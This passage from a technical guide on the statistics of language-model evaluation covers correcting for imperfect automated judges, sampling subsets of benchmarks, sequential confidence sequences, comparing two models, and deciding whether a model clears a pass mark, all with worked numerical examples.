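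Researchers sometimes have to assume that a grader's error rates on one kind of item also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find pairs of review comments that made similar points. In calibration, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Those pairs all involved AI reviewers, however, so applying the correction to pairs of human comments meant assuming the same error rates, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

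A small J makes the correction unreliable even without sharing. Fiedler's 95 per cent interval for Gemma's J in biology ran from −0.06 to 0.25. Dividing by a J of 0.09 multiplies every error by about 11, and the interval includes zero, where the correction is undefined. Having too few labels also makes the correction unreliable. On a catalogue of films, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Truncating such rates at zero hides the problem and leaves the underlying estimate unreliable.

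In less extreme cases, the correction can improve the estimate but leave it too uncertain to show which score is higher. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) separately corrected the scores in two versions of an interactive test. The difference between the versions fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, closer to the 7.0 points found by a more reliable rater, but the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7, which includes zero.

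### Certifying that failures are rare

Safety tests often ask only whether a model's failure rate is below some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert this into a limit on the failure rate that the judge reports. A model that fails exactly at the rate α has a reported rate of

(1 − q1) + Jα

For α = 5 per cent and the judge in the example, that is 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 13.5 per cent. The test certifies the model only if the reported rate is far enough below this value to allow for sampling error in both the benchmark and the calibration set.

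The allowance can be so large that hardly any model passes. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 judge-graded responses and 100 human labels, 95 of them on correct responses and 5 on incorrect ones. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula of Feng and colleagues passes a model only if the judge marks less than about 8.4 per cent of its responses as incorrect. But this judge marks 10 per cent of correct responses as incorrect, so the test would usually reject even a model that never fails. Without the judge, people could certify a failure rate below 5 per cent by grading 59 random responses and finding no failures. Feng and colleagues also find that their test beats human grading only when the judge is good, and that prediction-powered tests usually do better than theirs. They accept the weaker performance because evaluators can use their method to see how good a judge has to be.

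Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of false certification is at most 5 per cent plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of labelled failures. This is weaker than the 5 per cent limit they describe as a guarantee for finite samples. With five labelled failures, the remainder could be large. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate for very small calibration sets and rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson limits for those cases.

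If a grader reports no failures, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's error rates are, so it cannot account for failures the grader missed. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic check used to decide whether the agent could ship flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

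The usual upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures doesn't help either. If 100 conversations produce no flags, that limit is about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the grader catches every failure. It rises to about 15 per cent if the grader is known to catch only 20 per cent of failures. This check caught none of the 23 defects, so its true detection rate could be zero, in which case the absence of flags sets no limit.

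The check's language model had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart under brand voice. These scores did not affect the shipping decision, which depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. An evaluator should measure q1 and q0 for the final pass-or-fail decision, because the judge alone can be much more accurate than that decision.

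### When the judge is one of many possible judges

Without human labels, an evaluator can't estimate q1 or q0, but can still measure how much the score depends on the choice of judge. Messing calls the combined uncertainty from items, prompts, judges and repeated runs "total evaluation error". If scores vary between judges with variance U, averaging over M judges leaves a variance of about U/M. Adding benchmark items doesn't reduce this variance, just as it doesn't reduce the variance from the wording of the tested model's prompt.

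Messing measured these contributions on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four models. Three judges graded the responses under five versions of the grading prompt, with eight repetitions. Differences between the judges' average grades accounted for 44 per cent of the variance of the overall average. Differences in how judges reacted to particular responses added 17 per cent, and differences in how they reacted to the grading prompts added 12 per cent. The wording of the prompt by itself contributed less than half a per cent. In this application and another on political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than those that included all the sources, so the ordinary intervals would have to be two to three times as wide.

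Messing collected grades for 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons from three judges with five prompts each, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Nominal 95 per cent intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 comparisons they contained the true value only 78 per cent of the time. Intervals that included the variation between judges and prompts contained it at least 95 per cent of the time.

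The wider interval is for evaluators who want a result that doesn't depend on their choice of judge. It is too wide for a claim about a fixed panel of judges, where its coverage in Messing's simulations was 99 to 100 per cent. It also depends on a rough estimate of U from only three judges.

Using more judges reduces the error itself. On AILuminate, Messing projected that three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the original cost. Running all five prompts with eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost.

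Messing acknowledges that judges can agree and still be wrong. If all three favour longer answers, averaging their judgements won't remove that bias. On the Arena comparisons, combining the judges and prompts raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent when the judges rated answers on a five-point scale, but only from 68.3 to 69.6 per cent when they chose between two answers directly.

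## Running part of a benchmark or stopping early

Running every item can be too expensive, particularly when each item is a long task or needs an expert grader. An evaluator can save money by running a random subset, stopping once the score seems precise enough, or choosing items that earlier models' results suggest are informative.

### A random subset of a fixed benchmark

Suppose the evaluator wants the score the model would get if it answered all N items once. Each item then has a fixed but unknown outcome of 0 or 1, and the evaluator draws n of them at random without replacement. One draw has variance p(1 − p), where p is the full score. Two draws have a slightly negative covariance, because drawing a 1 leaves fewer 1s to draw.

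To find this covariance, imagine drawing all N items. Their total is certain, so its variance is zero. That variance consists of N variances of p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) covariances, so each covariance must be −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). For n draws, this gives

variance of the score = p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

Statisticians call the second factor the finite-population correction. If the basic formula gives n₀ = z²p(1 − p)/ε² items, the corrected number is

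n ≥ n₀N / (N − 1 + n₀)

For an accuracy of 50 per cent, a margin of five percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the basic formula gives a sample size of 385 items. For the same margin and confidence, 218 items are enough to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark of 500.

Hoeffding's formula gives 738 items in this case, more than the benchmark contains. In 1974 Robert Serfling published a version of Hoeffding's bound for draws without replacement, which divides the exponent by 1 − (n − 1)/N. Solving for n gives h(N + 1)/(N + h), where h is Hoeffding's number before rounding. The table lists both corrected numbers for a five-point margin at 95 per cent confidence.

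| Items in the benchmark | Normal formula, p = 0.5 | Serfling's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 89 |
| 500 | 218 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 278 | 425 |
| 5,000 | 357 | 644 |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 374 | 701 |

The correction greatly reduces the number of items needed on small benchmarks but barely changes it on large ones. It also requires a random subset. Taking the first 218 items in a file doesn't work, because many benchmarks list their items by subject.

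The smaller sample sizes apply only to estimating the score that one planned run would get on the full benchmark. For generalized accuracy, the 218 items are a sample from a much larger population, so the finite population correction does not apply and the margin is 6.6 points. For benchmark accuracy, the correction reduces the between-item variance V but not the within-item variance W. If V and W are equal, a five-point margin requires 278 of the 500 items.

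### Why stopping at a narrow interval can fail

An evaluator who can't guess the accuracy in advance may prefer to run items one at a time and stop when the interval is narrow enough. This doesn't make Hoeffding's interval less reliable, because its width depends only on the number of items, so the margin always reaches five points at item 738.

The width of the Wald interval depends on the score, so lucky runs stop early. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent, and the evaluator checks the interval after every item from the 30th onwards, stopping when the margin is five points or less. In 4 per cent of tests, the model passes all of the first 30 items, so the interval has zero width and the evaluator stops with a score of 100 per cent. If the model fails one of the first 30 items and passes the next nine, the test ends at 39 items with a score of 97.4 per cent. Across all such paths,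 the test stops with a score more than five points too high about 15 per cent of the time. A test with 139 items fixed in advance is off by more than five points, in either direction, about 5 per cent of the time.

Stopping when the interval excludes some threshold, such as a pass mark, causes a similar problem, because each new check is another chance for the interval to exclude the true accuracy. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 how often this happens with normally distributed data and equally spaced checks. If the true accuracy equals the pass mark, at least one 95 per cent interval excludes it 14 per cent of the time with five checks, 19 per cent with ten and 37 per cent with a hundred. With unlimited checks, an interval eventually excludes it in every test.

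### Intervals that allow continuous checking

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of items n, that all contain the true value together with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary confidence intervals guarantee this probability only for each n separately. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the joint guarantee is equivalent to coverage of at least 1 − δ whenever and for whatever reason the evaluator stops.

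The proof changes one step of the argument for Hoeffding's inequality. That argument applied Markov's inequality to exp(λ × sum of errors − nλ²/8), whose mean is at most 1. As items arrive, this quantity behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are never favourable. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that such a gambler has at most a probability δ of ever holding 1/δ, however long the play goes on. Using it in place of Markov's inequality, with δ/2 for each direction, gives a margin that holds for all n at once:

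ln(2/δ)/(nλ) + λ/8

With λ = 0.2 and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is five points at 738 items, the same as Hoeffding's. The evaluator can therefore check after every item without making the planned interval wider. An evaluator who wants to know whether accuracy exceeds 50 per cent can stop after roughly 106 items if the model scores about 70 per cent, because the interval then excludes 50 per cent.

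However, the margin never falls below 2.5 points, because λ/8 doesn't shrink. Averaging the exponential over many values of λ removes this floor. A sequence built this way and tuned to be narrowest at the planned size reaches a margin of five points at 922 items, 25 per cent more than Hoeffding's number. Howard and colleagues also give a simple closed formula, which needs about 1,717 items for pass-or-fail grades, but they recommend it only when simplicity is essential. One of their numerical versions stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary normal interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. An interval twice as wide needs four times as many items to reach the same margin.

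*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a confidence sequence that can be used for a random subset of a fixed benchmark. Its interval shrinks to a single point when the last item has been run. The method starts from a prior over the number of items the model would pass and updates it after each grade. The interval contains every number whose prior probability is less than 1/δ times its current probability. A poor prior makes the interval wider but doesn't affect its guarantee, because all the randomness comes from the order of the items. In one of the paper's examples, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, and 61 draws are enough to conclude that most are green.

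On a benchmark of 500 items, with a uniform prior and a score near 50 per cent, this interval reaches a five-point margin after roughly 360 items. A plan with a fixed sample size needs 218, so it is more efficient for an evaluator who only wants that margin. Continuous checking is useful when the evaluator may be able to answer a question early and stop the test.

Some confidence sequences rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) instead. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) derives them under weak assumptions, but their coverage is only approximate in finite samples. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes them from sequences that start only after some number of items but have a finite-sample guarantee from then on. Waiting until 30 items to start checking a CLT-based sequence does not provide that guarantee.

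### Cer-Eval and the cost of an adjustable margin

Cer-Eval applies sequential checking to language models. Wang and colleagues define the test sample complexity as the smallest n for which some procedure can meet two conditions together with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure has to reach the margin ε before running n items, and none of its intervals along the way may exclude the true value. If the grades have a bounded range and nothing else is known, this number grows in proportion to

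(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)) / ε²

The extra term comes from dividing the permitted error probability δ among the checks. If the kth doubling of the test size gets a share of δ proportional to 1/k², the usual ln(1/δ) increases by 2 ln k. After n items, k is about log₂ n, and n is roughly proportional to 1/ε², so the extra term grows like ln ln(1/ε). This double logarithm rises only from 1.10 at a margin of five points to 1.53 at one point.

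The term is needed only when the evaluator may change the margin during the test, or when the margin depends on the unknown accuracy, as it does when comparing the model with a pass mark. With a margin fixed in advance, Hoeffding's formula works without it. The constants matter more in practice. The simplest sequential algorithm that Wang and colleagues give stops when

√((2 ln(log n + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n)

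is no larger than ε. With the inner logarithm taken to base 2, as their proof implies, a five-point margin takes about 3,800 items, five times Hoeffding's number.

The full algorithm is designed to recover this loss by dividing the items into groups within which the model's results vary little. After a first batch is graded, it uses the text of those items to predict which ungraded ones will have similar results, and groups them accordingly. It calculates a mean and a margin for each group, then draws the next item from the group where one more grade would reduce the total uncertainty most. It regroups the items as grades arrive and stops when the weighted average of the group margins is small enough.

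Wang and colleagues report that this saves 20 to 40 per cent of the items for GPT-4o on MMLU, AlpacaEval and MATH, compared with running the whole dataset. That is a weak baseline when the evaluator accepts a wider margin than the whole dataset gives. At 1.5 times that margin, they report savings of 30 to 40 per cent on MMLU and MATH and 10 per cent on AlpacaEval. By Hoeffding's formula, the wider margin needs 1/2.25 as many items, so fixing the number in advance would save 56 per cent. The grouping did better in a simulation with 5,000 items in three clearly separated groups, saving nearly 60 per cent at a margin of two points, where fixing the number in advance would save 25 per cent.

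The proof of the savings also assumes that the groups are known beforehand, but the algorithm uses the grades to choose them, favoring the grouping with the narrowest interval. None of the reported intervals missed the true value, but this may only mean that the intervals are much wider than their stated confidence requires.

### Why groups help less with pass-or-fail grades

Wang and colleagues illustrate how large the savings could be with a dataset that has K difficulty levels and equally many items at each. The model's loss (its error on an item) lies between 0 and 1/K at the first level, between 1/K and 2/K at the second, and so on. With four levels and losses spread evenly within each level's range, the variance within a level is 1/192, one sixteenth of the variance over the whole dataset.

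Pass-or-fail grades are either 0 or 1, so no item can have a loss between a quarter and a half, as an essay marked on a fine scale might. The pass rate at a level can fall in that range, but the individual grades still vary. If the four levels have pass rates of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the variances within them are 0.109, 0.234, 0.234 and 0.109. Their average is 0.172, compared with 0.25 for the whole dataset, so grouping removes 31 per cent of the variance instead of 94 per cent.

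Even the finest groups can remove only V, so the noise from random responses, W, remains. If pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, perfect grouping would remove a third of the variance. If V and W were equal, it would halve the number of items needed. For a deterministic model, W is zero and the ideal groups are the items it passes and the items it fails, but an evaluator who could form those groups would already know the score.

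### Choosing items with the help of earlier models

Organisations that test hundreds of similar models can also use earlier models' results on the same items. Wu and colleagues do this with a method called Factorized Active Querying, which gives each model and each question a short list of numbers. It predicts the chance of a correct answer by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products. A new model starts with the average of the earlier models' lists. After each answer, the method updates the new model's list and picks the next question at random, favouring questions whose outcome is uncertain or would reveal most about the model.

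Favouring some questions would bias a simple average, so the method weights its results as importance sampling does. It starts with the predicted accuracy over the whole bank and adds a correction for each sampled question. The correction is the actual grade minus the predicted grade, divided by the product of the number of questions in the bank and the probability of choosing that question. The estimate is unbiased for the score on the fixed bank even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions reduce its variance.

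Wu and colleagues fitted the method to about 2,200 older models and tested it on 2,200 newer ones, with 100 repetitions for each. With complete records for the older models, it matched the interval width of uniform sampling using a quarter to a fifth as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave the same width as 7,515 sampled uniformly. Coverage was close to 95 per cent and showed no trend with release date or accuracy, although it fell short by up to one percentage point with the fewest questions. On a new benchmark with no records of its own, the gain was at most a factor of 1.32.

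The fivefold figure depends partly on the baseline, which is uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues give each question the same chance of inclusion, then divide the number of passes by the planned number of questions instead of the number drawn. The variance of this estimate is proportional to the accuracy p, whereas the variance from an ordinary random sample of fixed size is proportional to p(1 − p). At an accuracy of 40 per cent, a fivefold gain over this baseline is therefore a threefold gain over the ordinary sample. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 1.8 to 2.4 times over the strongest alternative they tested.

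The guarantee relies on a central limit theorem for sums in which each term may depend on earlier ones. It holds for large samples and isn't assured for a budget of 300 questions. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's bound to such sums, gives a finite-sample guarantee, but Wu and colleagues calculate that its margin with 1,200 answers is 1.57, which is uninformative because accuracy can only range from 0 to 1.

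This absurd result comes from the weights. The method reserves 5 per cent of its choices for uniform sampling, so a question's chance of selection may be as low as 0.05/N. The weight on its correction is then 1/0.05 = 20. Since the grade can be above or below the prediction, each term can span a range of up to 40, and the margin is

40 × √(ln 40 / (2 × 1,200)) = 1.57

The bound must hold even if all 1,200 terms span this full range, though in practice most are far smaller. The required number of answers grows with the square of the range, so guaranteeing a five-point margin this way would take about 1.2 million.

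A bound that uses the variance would require far fewer answers, as Wu and colleagues suggest. If each term were known to have a variance of 0.05, a fifth of the largest variance a grade can have, the version of Bernstein's inequality for dependent terms would require about 1,200 answers for a five-point margin. That is still more than the 738 that Hoeffding's inequality requires from a plain random sample. At this margin, an evaluator saves answers only by accepting the large-sample approximation.

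### Fixed sets of a hundred items

An older approach uses earlier models' results to choose one small set of items for every later model. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, grouped items that the same models tended to get right, kept the item closest to the centre of each group, and weighted it by the group's size. They also predicted results on the items left out using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's abilities and each item's difficulty. They concluded that 100 chosen items per test estimate a model's score to within about two points on average. For recent models, the average error in estimating the score on MMLU's 14,000 questions was 1.9 points.

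A random sample of 100 items has an average error of about four points when accuracy is near 50 per cent, so an average error of two points was a real improvement. The margin is wider than the average error, however. If the errors follow a normal curve, about 42 per cent of models are off by more than two points, and the margin that holds for 95 per cent of them is 4.9 points. A random sample would need nearly 400 items to get the same margin.

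With a random subset, the 95 per cent refers to repeated draws of the items and holds for any model, including one unlike all earlier models, whereas with a fixed set it describes how the errors varied over the models in the study. If the chosen items are unusually easy for a new model, it will score too high every time, and the error can't be detected from its results on those items.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested what happens when new models differ from earlier ones. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, first dividing the models at random and then using the weakest half to predict the scores of the strongest 30 per cent. The table gives average errors in percentage points. GP-IRT is the main estimator from *tinyBenchmarks*. The regression method predicts a model's full score from its results on random items, using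 weights learned from earlier models. AIPW works like prediction-powered inference, but its predictions come from earlier models' results instead of a judge's grades.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
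| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With 100 items and similar models, GP-IRT had an average error of 2.1 points, close to the original claim. For stronger models, the error was 3.4 points, slightly worse than the 3.1 points from a random sample. With 50 items and similar models, the regression method did better than GP-IRT even though it chose its items at random, so careful selection does not explain why these methods worked. The regression method failed badly on stronger models, and quadrupling the number of items barely helped because most of the error was bias.

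Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample of twice the size. Their averages support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where three methods with 50 items had errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample of 100. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports smaller prediction errors from a more flexible regression and a different way of choosing items, except when very few earlier results are available. However, its plotted comparisons split the models at random, which is the easier of the two tests.

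### Ranking models with a small subset

Developers often want to know only which of two models is better. An error that raises both scores equally does not change which model ranks higher. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, therefore measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, one selection method had a larger average error than random sampling but ranked pairs of models more reliably.

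Very small subsets could reliably rank only models whose scores were far apart. With ten MMLU items, scores had to differ by at least 20 points for random sampling and 12.5 for the *tinyBenchmarks* method. The best method needed a gap of at least 3 points on MMLU and 3.5 on MMLU-Pro. These gaps are too large for many practical comparisons. Among 32 models of similar size, 51 per cent of pairs differed by at most five points on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably rank such pairs with 25 items.

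From about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with the selection methods, and the smallest gap at which two models could be ranked reliably was two points or less. The two-point figure is an average over many pairs of existing models. The margin for a single model's score is wider: with 250 random items and a score near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin is about six points. Yauney and colleagues still consider ten chosen items enough for a general impression of a model.

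When a score needs a stated margin, it is safer to draw the items at random and use predictions from earlier results only to adjust the estimate, as AIPW does. If the new model is unlike earlier ones, the predictions save fewer items, but the estimate still approaches the right value as the sample grows.

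## A complete calculation, and what its result can be used for

A real test usually needs several corrections at once. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a model's generalized accuracy on reading questions to within three percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and results from earlier models suggest an accuracy of about 80 per cent. Each passage has four questions, and an automatic grader marks the answers. The evaluator fixes the number of items in advance.

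### From 683 items to 4,200

Adding up variances is the safest method. A margin of three points at 95 per cent confidence allows a standard error of 0.03/1.96, or 0.0153, and a variance of 0.000234. With independent items and a perfect grader, each grade has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing 0.16 by 0.000234 gives 683 items, whereas Hoeffding's formula gives 2,050.

Suppose the correlation between questions on the same passage is 0.2. Each item then has a covariance of 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032 with each of the three others on its passage. Together these add 0.096 to the variance per item, raising it from 0.16 to 0.256, which requires 1,093 items.

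The grader passes 95 per cent of correct responses and fails 90 per cent of incorrect ones, so q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.90 and J = 0.85. The expected score is 78 per cent instead of 80, and the evaluator removes this bias with the Rogan–Gladen correction. We assume for now that the evaluator knows both rates exactly and that the grader's mistakes on different responses are independent. A grade has a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, and dividing by J² gives 0.2375 in place of 0.16. The 0.096 from the passages stays the same, because independent mistakes don't make related items more alike. The total is 0.3335, which requires 1,424 items, or 356 passages.

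Multiplying 683 by one factor for the passages and another for the grader overstates the number of items needed, giving 1,622, because it treats the grader's mistakes as if they were correlated within passages.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate q1 and q0. Suppose people have labelled 500 responses, of which 400 are correct and 100 incorrect. By the formula that Lee and colleagues use, this adds

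(0.8² × 0.95 × 0.05/400 + 0.2² × 0.90 × 0.10/100) / 0.85² = 0.000155

to the variance of the corrected accuracy. That is about two thirds of the permitted 0.000234, and running more items doesn't reduce it. The items have to fit into the remaining third, so the evaluator needs three times as many.

| What the plan allows for | Variance per item | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items, perfect grader | 0.160 | 683 |
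| Four related items per passage | 0.256 | 1,093 |
| Grader with known error rates | 0.334 | 1,424 |
| Error rates estimated from 500 labels | 0.334, plus a fixed 0.000155 | about 4,200 |

Hoeffding's bound gives 2,050 items, which is about three times the earlier figure of 683 but less than half of what this test needs. With 2,050 items and the same 500 labels, the corrected accuracy has a margin of 3.5 points and is within three points of the true accuracy about 91 per cent of the time. The uncorrected score is that close about 82 per cent of the time.

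Hoeffding's inequality still works if the evaluator counts passages instead of items and uses 0.85 × 0.03 as the margin for the raw score. Even when the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, it then requires 2,837 passages, or 11,348 items, which is about eight times the 1,424 items required by the normal formula.

### Cheaper ways to reach the same margin

The number of labels is the main constraint in this plan. With fewer than about 331 labels, in the same proportions of correct and incorrect responses, no number of items would give a margin of three points. A second batch of 500 labels would reduce the number of items needed by about 2,080. Changing the proportions would help little, since even the best split of 500 labels requires more than 4,000 items.

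The evaluator could also collect several responses to each item. Suppose the variance of 0.16 divides equally into V = 0.08 between items and W = 0.08 within them. Four responses per item reduce the contribution of W to 0.02 and the variance from grader mistakes from 0.078 to 0.019, while V and the covariance within passages don't change. If the error rates are known, the total is 0.215 and 920 items are enough, though they take 3,680 responses. This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent across responses, so it doesn't cover wrong answer keys.

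If the 500 labelled responses are a random sample of those under test, the tuned prediction-powered method may be a better option. By the usual large-sample formula, it needs only about 1,570 items, including the 500 that people labelled.

| Plan for a margin of three points | Human labels | Items | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 500 | 4,208 | 4,208 |
| Same, with twice the labels | 1,000 | 2,128 | 2,128 |
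| Same, with four times the labels | 2,000 | 1,708 | 1,708 |
| 500 labels, four responses per item | 500 | 2,720 | 10,880 |
| Tuned prediction-powered method | 500 | 1,572 | 1,572 |
| People grade one item from each passage | 683 | 683 | 683 |

The plan in the last row requires people to grade 183 more responses than the original plan does, but it needs no automatic grader and about 3,500 fewer items, although the items must come from 683 different passages. The Rogan–Gladen correction makes more sense when the labels already exist from an earlier test and the grader's error rates haven't changed.

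### When two models differ by three points

Suppose this model scores 80 per cent and another scores 83, each with a margin of three points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add, so the margin for the difference is √2 times three points, or about 4.2 points. The three-point lead could therefore easily be due to chance.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a stricter test. Intervals of ±3 points overlap until the scores are six points apart, but any difference above 4.2 points is statistically significant, meaning that the 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when two such intervals just touch, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally accurate) is about 0.006.

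If both models answer the same items, the errors are not independent, and the part they share cancels in the difference. Miller gives the paired standard error as

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two models' grades on the same items. If r is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference is the same as that of one score. Wang found that this holds approximately for many benchmarks and suggests it as a rule of thumb. The margin for the difference is then three points, so a lead of three points is a borderline result.

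Pairing saves less when the models are less alike. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. The standard error was 1.28 points with pairing, and the models' separate standard errors imply about 1.6 without it. Matching the paired precision without pairing would take over 50 per cent more questions. Even so, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing, and only three did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

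Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval for an evaluator to tell them apart from their separate scores. A difference of only 2 to 4 points is enough if the evaluator compares the models problem by problem and averages many responses. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave each HumanEval score a separate interval of about seven points on each side. By the √2 rule, readers could trust only differences of at least about ten points, and Wang notes that many of the report's comparisons involve smaller differences.

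Using the same grader for two models can also make the difference between their scores more precise than either score. In the plan with 4,208 items, two thirds of the variance in each corrected accuracy comes from the same 500 labels. If the grader has the same error rates for both models, the difference between their corrected accuracies is the difference between their raw scores divided by J, so an error in estimating J changes a three-point difference by only about a tenth of a point. The margin for the difference is about 2.5 points even if the models answer different items. If the error rates differ between the models, the comparison is biased, and adding more items or shared labels will not remove the bias.

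### How many items it takes to detect a difference

A margin of three points for the difference isn't enough to detect a true difference of three points reliably. The observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it, so the test would find a significant result only about half the time. The probability of finding a real difference is called the power of the test. For a power of 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of items is

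n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference per item) / (difference)²

Detecting a difference between two models takes about twice as many items as estimating that difference within a margin of the same size. Suppose both models have accuracy near 80 per cent and their grades have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference between their grades on an item is then 0.16, and detecting a difference of three points takes about 1,400 independent items with a perfect grader. Without pairing, it takes about 2,800.

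Miller's figure of 969 questions comes from the same formula with a variance of 1/9. Miller assumes that item scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that generating responses adds no noise. Miller gives the correlation between the two models' scores as 0.5, but a variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. A correlation of 0.5 would give a variance of 1/12 and require only 727 questions.

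The assumption about noise matters far more than this slip. If the evaluator grades one response per question as a pass or fail, each model adds a within-question variance of 1/6. The total variance rises from 1/9 to 4/9, and the test needs 3,876 questions. With ten responses per question, it needs 1,260. Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. That minimum suits evaluators who average many responses or read the model's probabilities directly, but it is too low for those who grade a single response per question. In another of Miller's examples, a benchmark of 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one response per question and 7.5 points with ten.

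Even a very large benchmark can fail to separate models with similar scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Each would be significant at the 5 per cent level if tested alone, but not after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't use a paired comparison, which might have separated some of these models.

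Showing that two models are equally good requires an interval for the difference in their accuracy that lies entirely within some tolerance of zero, not just a failure to find a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many items this takes for a tolerance of two points and a power of 80 per cent, assuming no true difference. The typical number is 2,164 on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, a harder benchmark. The number depends on how often the two models get different grades on the same item and has little to do with the benchmark's difficulty.

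### Deciding whether a model clears a pass mark

How small the margin needs to be depends on how far the model's accuracy is from the pass mark. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent and the evaluator passes it only if the whole 95 per cent interval lies above the mark. With a margin of three points, the model has about a 90 per cent chance of passing if the mark is 75 per cent, but only a 26 per cent chance if the mark is 78.

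For a mark c and a true accuracy p, the number of independent items that gives an 80 per cent chance of a clear result is approximately

n = (1.96√(c(1 − c)) + 0.84√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − c)²

| Pass mark, for a model with 80% accuracy | Items |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 150 |
| 75% | about 560 |
| 78% | about 3,300 |
| 79% | about 12,900 |

If the accuracy equals the mark, no number is enough.

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested whether the best model's accuracy on Australian clinical rules was above or below 95 per cent. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7 per cent, with a Wilson interval from 87.1 to 96.0. Because the interval includes 95 per cent, the result was inconclusive. Epstein calculates that if the score stayed the same, about 350 questions would put the whole interval below 95 per cent.

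That number is very sensitive to the answer keys. Before Epstein corrected one outdated key out of 137, the model had 126 correct answers and the estimate was about 205 questions. The correction raised the estimate by 70 per cent because it reduced the distance to the mark from 3.0 to 2.3 points, and the formula divides by the square of that distance.

Even 350 questions would probably be too few for a reliable decision. If the model's true accuracy is 92.7 per cent, its score on a new set is about as likely to be above that figure as below it, so the interval would exclude 95 per cent only about half the time. Raising the chance of excluding it to 80 per cent takes about 790 questions. Epstein points out that the rule sets no maximum number of questions, so adding more and checking again would increase the chance of a wrong verdict. Epstein also raised the mark from its original 90 per cent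 after seeing earlier results.

### Auditing a published score

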